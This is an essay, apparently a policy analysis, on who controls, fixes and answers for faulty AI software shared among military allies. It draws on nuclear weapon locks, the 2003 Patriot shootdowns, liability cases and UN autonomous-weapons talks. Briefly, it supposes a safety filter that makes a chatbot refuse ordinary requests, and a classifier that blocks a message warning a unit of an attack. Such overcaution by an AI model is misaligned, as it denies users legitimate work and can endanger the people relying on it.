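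The framework concerns models before release, not fixes to military systems, but allied forces may use the same models. Suppose a classified test reveals that a certain kind of request makes a chatbot leak files, and the developer adds a filter. British staff may notice only that the new version refuses some ordinary requests. They can't tell whether the filter is protecting them or is faulty. If they go back to the old version, the chatbot can leak files again.

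Secrecy also means that a fix needs more testing. If British testers know that a change concerns snow, they can try 299 snowy scenes, as in the earlier calculation. If the Americans say only that the new version "improves safety", and the British have to check 50 possible conditions, they need 299 scenes for each, or 14,950 in total. To reduce this, the Americans could let a British official with the right clearance read the full report in Washington and then tell the RAF what to test, without passing on everything the Americans had found.

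### The locks on NATO's nuclear weapons

The United States has imposed a safeguard on weapons inside the alliance before. By 1960 it had stationed nuclear weapons in several NATO countries for use with those countries' aircraft and missiles. American troops were supposed to keep custody of the warheads. Members of Congress who toured the bases that year found some bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with only one American sentry to prevent an unauthorised take-off.

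A country that owns a weapon may choose a quite different safeguard from its closest ally. In June 1962 President Kennedy decided to put permissive action links on the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. These locks prevent a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The Americans controlled the codes, and some of their commanders worried that a code might not arrive in time in a war. Britain did not fit coded locks to the bombs it built for its own air force. Those bombs used a simple key until Britain retired the last of them in 1998.

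The locks suggest that allies can accept a safeguard they don't control if its purpose is narrow and they understand it. It probably also helped that Kennedy's decision covered American units' weapons as well as allied ones. An American rule that restricted only the allies' copies of an AI model would be harder to accept.

The comparison with AI is poor in other ways. If the Americans refused to send a code, the bomb stayed harmless, but if they refuse to send a fix, the faulty software keeps running. The lock also left the weapon's behaviour unchanged once opened, whereas retraining can add new errors. It guarded against unauthorised users, while the ambulance label misleads authorised ones. The warheads belonged to the United States, and a decision to use them would have been extremely rare, but an ally owns the drones it has bought and needs their software every day. An air-defence crew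 may have only seconds to decide, and a wrong identification can kill an ally's aircrew, as it did when a US Patriot battery shot down an RAF jet in 2003.

Blycha and colleagues suggest a modern version of the lock. For certain kinds of attack, an autonomous weapon could use force only if separate checks, each made on behalf of a different designated officer, all approved it. If one officer were American and another British, each country would in effect hold a key. But if both checks relied on the same wrong label, both could approve a strike on the ambulance.

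### Replaceable models

Wei and Shu propose that the state own everything around the model. Government software would send each task to a model, apply the limits on use, keep the logs and control rollbacks. The model would be a part the government could replace. Buyers would ask in advance whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. Allies could use different models as long as they had compatible ways to record where information came from, what limits apply to it and who approved its use.

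Switching to another company's model would help the RAF if its current supplier refused to provide a fix. But if both models are American, the US government may still be able to block updates to both. To protect against that, the RAF would need a model from another country or a copy that it is allowed to keep and modify.

A common format does not make two models equally reliable. Suppose both label vehicles as military trucks with 90 per cent confidence, but one is right nine times out of ten and the other only seven. A coalition that acted on these labels would make three times as many mistakes with the second model. The shared interface would therefore have to include each model's measured error rates. Wei and Shu offer a conceptual argument and no experiments, so it is unknown how easily a force could replace a model during operations.

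### National copies with local update rights

The RAF could retrain the ambulance software on Norwegian images without waiting for an American team if it had its own copy and permission to change it. Britain wanted this kind of freedom for the F-35 in 2006, and Israel has much of it. Such freedom should be far more practical for a small vision model than for a fighter. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35. Retraining a model that labels vehicles might take weeks if the RAF had the training images and enough engineers.

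The disadvantage is that each ally's own version adds to the problem of mixed versions. If six air forces each retrain the model, 15 pairs of forces may exchange labels from different software. Each new version could contain faults that only its owner knows about. The Americans might also refuse to help with a fault in software that British engineers had changed.

A contract could give an ally a narrower set of rights that it would use more often. For example, the RAF could always ban a use, add a filter or return to an earlier version, while the American team kept responsibility for retraining. The developer could also place the weights, training code and whatever data it may lawfully share in escrow with a trusted third party, as companies already do with ordinary software. The RAF could then take over if the developer went bankrupt or support stopped for more than, say, 30 days. But the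 American government would have to agree to the release in advance, or the deposit might be useless in the kind of dispute it was meant for.

### Joint boards and shared registers

A joint board could approve one version for all the allies that use a system. This would save them from repeating the same tests, and the board could also decide whether the old software should stay in use. But a joint board can be slow. Suppose six governments must agree, and each has an 80 per cent chance of answering within a week, independently of the others. The chance that all six answer in time is only about 26 per cent. If only four need to agree, the chance that enough of them answer in time rises to about 90 per cent.

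The board could therefore recommend a version by majority and let any member decline it. A state that declined would have to tell the others which version it was keeping and why. Even a majority vote is too slow for a warning, so any member should be able to send one immediately. Members would also need access to the secret reasons for a fix to understand what they were voting on.

A shared register would be cheaper than a board and useful even without one. It would list the software version, the date of the last check, the known faults and the national limits on use for each group of drones. The American map software could check the register before displaying a British label. A drone that had not reported its version recently should count as having the old one. Otherwise, a broken link or a unit too embarrassed to report old software could make the coalition look better protected than it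 is.

An enemy who obtained the complete register could learn which forces had drones that still failed in snow. Blycha and colleagues propose that each state keep its own register and let allies verify entries in it. The American software could then check whether it may rely on a particular label, and the British register would return yes or no without revealing how many drones still had the fault. Someone who made enough queries could still infer a lot, so the states would have to control who could make them.

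Of the four proposals, a register is probably the one to try first. No one would have to give up control of software, and the states could start with one system and a few fields. If a supplier withholds an update from an ally, though, a register would only make the delay visible.

### One supplier or national control?

A single supplier can correct one version, test it once and send it to every ally, so none has to guess which software produced another's labels. Small air forces get fixes they could not build themselves, and fewer people have access to secret code. Bronk argued that countries which also rely on America for targeting, communications and munitions have bigger worries than F-35 updates. An independent copy of the ambulance software would be of limited use to the RAF if the drones still needed an American satellite link.

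The supplier also depends on its customers. After the kill-switch reports, officials in Portugal and Canada said they were reconsidering their fighter plans. Greg Bagwell, a former RAF officer, described part of the dependency as a "two way street" and noted that the British company BAE Systems, a major F-35 contractor, earned 42 per cent of its revenue in the United States in 2023 (TWZ). This mutual dependence should make Washington reluctant to cut off an important customer, but it gives much less protection to a small country with little industry.

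Yet each state has to answer for what its own forces do, and it cannot do that properly if it has to keep using software it believes is dangerous. The supplier may also have other priorities. An American programme office preparing for a desert war might leave the snow fix until spring without meaning the RAF any harm.

It is probably safest to let every country restrict or roll back its own copies immediately, and to leave retraining to a shared team with a deadline and the backing of an escrow deposit. Countries that chose different versions would have to label their data by version. An ally should ask for these rights before it signs the purchase contract, while the supplier still wants the sale, although Britain did not get the source code even though it asked before signing in 2006.

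## Who answers when a fix is late, faulty or refused?

Suppose an American strike in Norway hits one of the snow-covered ambulances and kills a patient and two medics. Everyone who handled the fix can blame somebody else. The commander followed the manual, the programme office was waiting for test results, and the developer had already offered a new version.

Who should answer depends on whether the fix was late, caused the error itself, or was refused. A developer may have refused to build it, an official to approve it, or a government to release or install it. The table sets out what each party could reasonably owe. Much of this is good practice, and only some of it is legally binding.

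| | The fix is late | The fix is faulty | Somebody refuses the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Stop relying on the function, or check it another way | Stop using the new version and report the errors | Use the system only where it is lawful without the fix |
| Approving official | Decide by a set date and sign for the risk in the meantime | Show that the tests covered likely side effects | Give written reasons and order a temporary safeguard |
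| Developer | Warn users before a cure exists | Disclose known weaknesses and help with a rollback | Give others enough information to reduce the danger |
| State | Provide money, staff and a way to deliver the fix | Investigate, and compensate victims where the law requires it | Answer for what its forces do, and warn allies who have the same system |

### Can an uninstalled fix break the law of war?

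Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military and has no special protection of the kind ambulances have. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected. When the UK joined the protocol, it stated that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

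These duties concern attacks, so keeping a drone with old software in a hangar does not breach them. States also don't have to own the best technology. Compliance depends on what the planners knew and could have done. If they knew that the labels failed in snow and relied on one without looking at the video, they probably breached Article 57, whether or not a fix existed. If they studied the video and reasonably took the vehicle for a truck, they probably did not, even if the corrected software was unused at a depot.

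Failing to install a fix matters most when the unit has no other good check. A commander would struggle to argue that installing the new version was not feasible if it had passed its tests, took an hour to install and arrived in a quiet week. The commander would have a much better excuse if the unit had been under attack and would have lost its video for that hour.

The same reasoning applies to temporary safeguards. If the software labels 20 vehicles a day as military trucks in snow, and an analyst needs three minutes to check each one carefully, checking them all takes an hour a day. Few headquarters could call that impracticable, so a late fix seldom excuses a strike based on the label alone.

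Planners may rely on a faulty fix in good faith if its test results gave them reason to trust it. That defence weakens with each report of new errors they receive.

Even a serious mistake rarely makes anyone a war criminal. In October 2015 a US gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The aircraft's systems for sending video and messages had failed during the flight. US investigators found that some of those involved had violated the law of war, but the military concluded that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary measures, and none faced criminal charges. By contrast, an officer who knowingly let subordinates attack ambulances could be guilty of a war crime.

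### When the faulty system came from an ally

A state is responsible for its own forces' strikes, whoever wrote the software. A supplier state's responsibility is harder to establish. Under Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for helping another to commit a wrongful act if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be wrongful if the helping state committed it. According to the commission's commentary, the helping state must also intend its help to facilitate the act. A government that sells a faulty vehicle detector normally wants it to work, so this intent would usually be hard to show.

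Suppose the Americans know about the snow fault but don't tell the RAF for three weeks because of a disclosure review. A British crew trusts the label and strikes an ambulance. The British attack may well have been lawful, since the crew had no reason to doubt the label. If so, there was no wrongful act for the Americans to assist. The Americans knew about the fault but didn't carry out the attack, so possibly neither state breached Article 57.

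Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to "respect and to ensure respect" for the conventions, may partly close this gap. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reads this as a duty to do what they reasonably can to prevent violations by others, including their partners. On that reading, a state would find it hard to defend keeping quiet about a known fault, because a warning takes so little effort. The United States rejects the broad reading. Its position would be weaker if American staff ran the software and passed the labels to British planners, since they would then be taking part in the operation.

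The receiving state can't put all the blame on its supplier either. In June 2015 Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the secondary explosions killed at least 70 civilians. An independent Dutch commission reported in 2025 that the Netherlands had depended heavily on American intelligence and had too little insight of its own. An air force has a similar problem if it uses an ally's model without knowing the model's error rates.

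Compensation depends largely on agreements signed long before the accident. Under the standard terms of a US government arms sale, the buyer agrees to protect the United States against claims for death, injury or damage connected with the sale. In NATO's 1951 Status of Forces Agreement, members also waived claims against one another for the death or injury of their own troops on duty. Goussac and Boulanin write that the contract stage determines who is accountable for certain risks and failures. An ally that wants prompt warnings, or help with the costs when a fix is faulty, therefore has to ask for them in the contract.

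### Why soldiers can't sue the US government

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for the negligence of its employees. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that the act does not cover injuries to service members that are "incident to service". One claimant was the widow of a soldier killed in a barracks fire, which she blamed on a defective heating plant. Under the Feres rule, soldiers and their families can't win damages from the government for harm caused by a programme office's delay in making a safety fix, however careless the delay. They receive military benefits instead.

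A claim by the ambulance patient's family would also fail, because the act excludes claims arising from combat in wartime and claims arising in a foreign country. The US military sometimes makes voluntary payments to civilian victims, but making one isn't an admission of fault and doesn't require anyone to explain what happened to the fix.

### The three conditions of *Boyle*

Soldiers can sue a contractor, but the contractor often has a strong defence. David Boyle, a US Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned in 1983 when his aircraft crashed into the sea off Virginia. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded $725,000. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if:

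1. the United States approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them; and
3. the supplier warned the United States about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that designing military equipment involves trading safety against combat effectiveness, and that this choice belongs to the government. If juries could second-guess it by making contractors pay damages, the contractors would pass the cost back to the government. He included the duty to warn because the defence would otherwise reward contractors for keeping quiet about risks.

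Scalia also gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number. If the helicopters happen to have hatches that open outwards, the government has no significant interest in that feature and the defence does not apply. The same reasoning seems to fit a chatbot that the Pentagon takes in the form the company sells to everyone.

A developer that updates its own safety stack would probably struggle to meet the requirement for approved specifications. Suppose a company such as OpenAI installs a new classifier that no official has seen, and hours later the classifier blocks a message that would have warned a unit of an attack. The company could argue that the Pentagon approved the whole arrangement, including the company's freedom to make changes. But the requirement is meant to ensure that an official considered the feature in question, and lower courts have since refused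 to count a rubber stamp as approval.

A fixed copy that the Pentagon has tested and accepted is a better candidate, but nobody can write a precise specification for billions of weights. The parties could instead specify behaviour, with error limits like those that lawyers could set for weapons reviews, and agree which tests a classifier update must pass. An update within those limits could reasonably be considered government-approved. No court appears to have decided such a case for an AI model.

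The legal defence could slow fixes, since cautious company lawyers may want an official's signature before engineers change a filter. A short test and a notice to a named officer would give the company some evidence of approval, though a notice that nobody reads might be no better than approval given without review.

The duty to warn also has a weakness, because it covers only dangers the supplier actually knows about. A developer that finds the snow fault must tell the Pentagon or risk losing its protection, but it has nothing to report if it never looked. Once warned, the Pentagon may decide to keep using the software, and some courts have treated long use of a product despite full knowledge of its defect as approval of the design. The developer is then better protected and the soldier worse off, because the soldier's family cannot sue the government and probably cannot sue the company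 either.

Contractors have also sometimes escaped liability because the claims against them arose from combat. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Relatives sued the government and the makers of the ship's air-defence system, but a federal appeals court dismissed all the claims on that ground in 1992. Courts have disagreed about how far this defence protects contractors.

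### What *Smith* decided in Britain

British troops have more scope to sue. In 1987, Parliament suspended the government's immunity from their claims, although a minister can restore it for a particular war. The UK Supreme Court considered equipment failures in *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), which combined several cases from Iraq.

In one case, a British Challenger 2 tank fired on another near Basra in March 2003, killing Corporal Stephen Allbutt and another soldier and wounding two more. Allbutt's widow and the two survivors argued that the Ministry of Defence should have fitted the tanks with available technology to identify friendly vehicles and trained the crews better. Other families, whose relatives were killed when roadside bombs hit lightly armoured Snatch Land Rovers, relied partly on the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

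The ministry asked the court to dismiss the claims without a trial. It relied on combat immunity, a rule that soldiers owe no duty of care during combat. The judges refused, by four votes to three, to extend that immunity to decisions about equipment and training taken far from the fighting. All seven agreed that the convention protected British soldiers in Iraq. Lord Hope, for the majority, warned that courts must not impose unrealistic or excessive duties on the armed forces. Lord Mance, dissenting, feared that lawsuits over military decisions would become almost inevitable.

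The court did not find that the ministry had been negligent. It left for trial the questions of whether the missing equipment would have prevented the deaths and how far judges should defer to officials who must divide a limited budget.

A software fix would also raise the question of where combat immunity begins. If a programme office in England takes two months to approve the ambulance fix, the delay looks like the equipment decisions in *Smith*, and a family whose son died because of it might get to trial. If a commander in Norway postpones the installation during an attack, immunity probably applies. Many updates will fall between these two cases, because software can reach a unit during an operation, which new armour can seldom do.

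Time limits have become stricter since then. Under a 2021 act, courts generally cannot allow injury and death claims from overseas operations more than six years after the event, or after the claimant learned the relevant facts. Families may need that long just to discover that a fix existed, especially if the fault report is secret.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, one battery destroyed an RAF Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Between those two incidents, a US F-16 pilot who believed an enemy radar was tracking him fired on a Patriot radar but injured nobody.

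The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, identified several causes of the Tornado's loss:

- The Patriot computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just those that Iraq might have.
- The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered the battery's coded signal, did not respond. The board suspected a power failure of which the aircrew had no warning.
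- The battery was operating without its full communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider air picture.
- The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and to trust the system.

The board recommended changes to the classification criteria, the rules for opening fire and how batteries operated alone. It also called for better checks on the identification equipment in British aircraft.

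In the F/A-18 case, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Scharre describes in *Army of None* (2018) how a precaution failed. The battery was in automatic mode, but the crew kept the launchers on standby so that they could not fire. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", expecting to give a separate order to fire, but the system fired by itself. The safeguard depended on everybody remembering that launchers made ready in automatic mode could fire without another order, much as the ban on vehicle labels depends on every analyst remembering the snow.

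In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance. It called for better identification equipment, a shared air picture and more control by the operators. These changes would require new software, displays and training. Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles in a war with about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties, so the crews were far more likely to meet a friendly aircraft than an enemy missile. The identification equipment had already performed badly in many exercises, and the task force was puzzled that this had never led to a proper fix.

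The Army later improved the software that classifies targets. A more reliable identification standard, Mode 5, did not fully replace the old one until about 2020, some 17 years after the shootdowns. Neither government appears to have published a list of what changed after each recommendation, and no member of either Patriot crew appears to have faced a court martial. Punishing the crews would not have repaired the software, and officials who had known about the identification problem for years had more time to act than a crew with one minute to respond.

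### A named official

Senator Gillibrand's bill, S. 4656, tries to settle in advance who answers for a system. For each "high-consequence" use of AI, the bill in the version published by the U.S. Senate would require a clearly identified human decision-maker or chain of decision-makers. These people would need:

- documented instructions on the mission and its limits;
- training on how the system fails;
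- enough information to understand its important outputs, as far as this is technically possible;
- the "authority and practical ability" to pause, override or switch it off; and
- a procedure for passing strange results and serious incidents to someone more senior.

The ambulance software would almost certainly qualify, because the bill's list includes AI that supports lethal targeting. But the bill's reporting duty applies only to companies that supply frontier models. The words "practical ability" would matter for drones in the field, because an officer with no link to them can't switch off their labels, even if the rules allow it.

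An official no lower than an under secretary or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve each such use in writing. Before signing, the official would have to ensure that the Pentagon had documented the system's known failure modes, written down when operators must switch it off, and prepared a fallback. If the system later failed in a documented way, the official could hardly claim not to have known of the risk.

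The clause leaves gaps on fixes. The named person can stop the system but needn't have the money or authority to get it repaired. A "chain of decision-makers" could also be so long that nobody feels responsible. The Pentagon would give Congress the names 15 days before it first deployed a category of AI, or up to 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. However, the bill does not require a new notice when the person changes jobs or the developer retrains the model. It also sets no specific penalty for leaving a known fault unfixed.

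Britain has tried something similar in military aviation. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review criticised the ministry, two companies and several named individuals for a safety assessment that had missed the danger. The ministry then created the Military Aviation Authority and made named senior officers, called duty holders, personally accountable for risks to life. Duty holders can restrict flying or ground aircraft. A duty holder for the ambulance software would have to sign off on each week that the old version stayed in use, and could demand the money to replace it.

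Basumallik and colleagues report that the House draft of the next defence policy act would require procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force with AI. Those procedures should help establish who ordered a strike, but they would be less useful for finding out who delayed a fix, because programme managers and disclosure officials don't authorise force.

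Section 1654 of the fiscal 2026 defence act also rules out one way of shifting blame, by making the decision to fire a missile-defence weapon a government function that only federal employees or the armed forces may perform. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, notes that the section bars the Pentagon from buying missile interception as a subscription service. He adds, however, that the act does not stop the spread of subscriptions for surveillance and targeting software, where a company may control both the faulty software and its fix.

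### Congress and the auditors

Since courts hear so few of these cases, much of the accountability in the United States has to come from Congress, which can summon officials, withhold money and write a fix into law. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the fiscal 2025 defence act requires yearly reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys, including any that received a waiver. They warn that waivers from earlier years may not appear in those reports. A weapon with a known fault could therefore stay in use under an old waiver, and the congressional committees might receive no new information about it.

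GAO can reconstruct what happened and recommend changes, as it did for the Patriot's clock error and the cuts to the testing office. But it can't order the Pentagon to install anything, and its Patriot report came out about a year after the deaths at Dhahran. The Pentagon's inspector general has better access to secret programmes and can investigate individuals, though the Secretary of Defense can block some investigations on national security grounds.

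All of them need records. Toh describes an Army memo that called a new battlefield communications system a "black box" in which the Army could not control who had access to what. The Army has since said it reduced these problems. If nobody logs which version produced a label and who had read the warning about snow, an investigator can't tell whether the fix came late or a commander ignored the warning. S. 4656 would require logs good enough for investigations, which may do more for accountability than the names.

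### What states have promised one another

The most direct international promise about faulty systems is in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. It calls for safeguards against failures, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. It also says states should check that critical safety features have not deteriorated in systems that keep learning or updating, which comes close to a promise of regression testing. However, the declaration isn't legally binding and sets no deadline for correcting a fault or telling an ally about it.

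Support for such promises has weakened. At the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the final document, and the United States and China were not among them. The document's principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and testing.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon and has 128 member states, could lead to something stronger. Its expert group on lethal autonomous weapons spent three years drafting elements of an agreement. Under the draft that preceded the group's last session, human control included the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon, and only a human could change its targets and mission, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of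 Governmental Experts* (2026). Another paragraph required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In a working paper for the session, the ICRC (2026) treated that paragraph as a way to implement the ban on indiscriminate attacks.

The group agreed on a weaker text in early September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text affirms the need for human control and judgment but drops references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to design and development. The organisation blames Russia and the United States, among others. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that Washington wanted flexibility on how people exercise their judgment. The cuts matter because engineers make most safety fixes during development,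 and investigators need traceability to find out which version fired. Human Rights Watch doesn't list the power to deactivate among the cuts, but that alone doesn't prove the text kept it.

States also disagree about what the remaining words mean. According to a UN transcript, Turkey said that the references to control and judgment create no new legal standards and don't require constant human control. The definition of an autonomous weapon is uncertain too. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that this could include parts of a network that merely might contribute to an attack, and might even make them subject to weapons reviews. The ambulance software would not count by itself, because it advises a person,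 but it might if the same labels could also reach an autonomous weapon.

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately. About 100 states backed the talks, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

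Opponents of a new instrument argue that existing law is sufficient. The chair of the expert group told Reuters, in an interview carried by ThePrint, that other states see gaps in accountability. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed a line in the draft under which responsibility cannot pass to machines. The opponents' argument is reasonable for the strike itself, since Article 57 already applies to an analyst who trusts a label she knows to be unreliable. It is much less convincing for the weeks before the strike, because a delayed fix usually spreads responsibility among people in several offices and two or three countries, and existing law barely covers most of them. A new instrument could help by requiring each state to tell others that use the same system about a dangerous fault, but none of the published accounts of the September text mentions such a duty.
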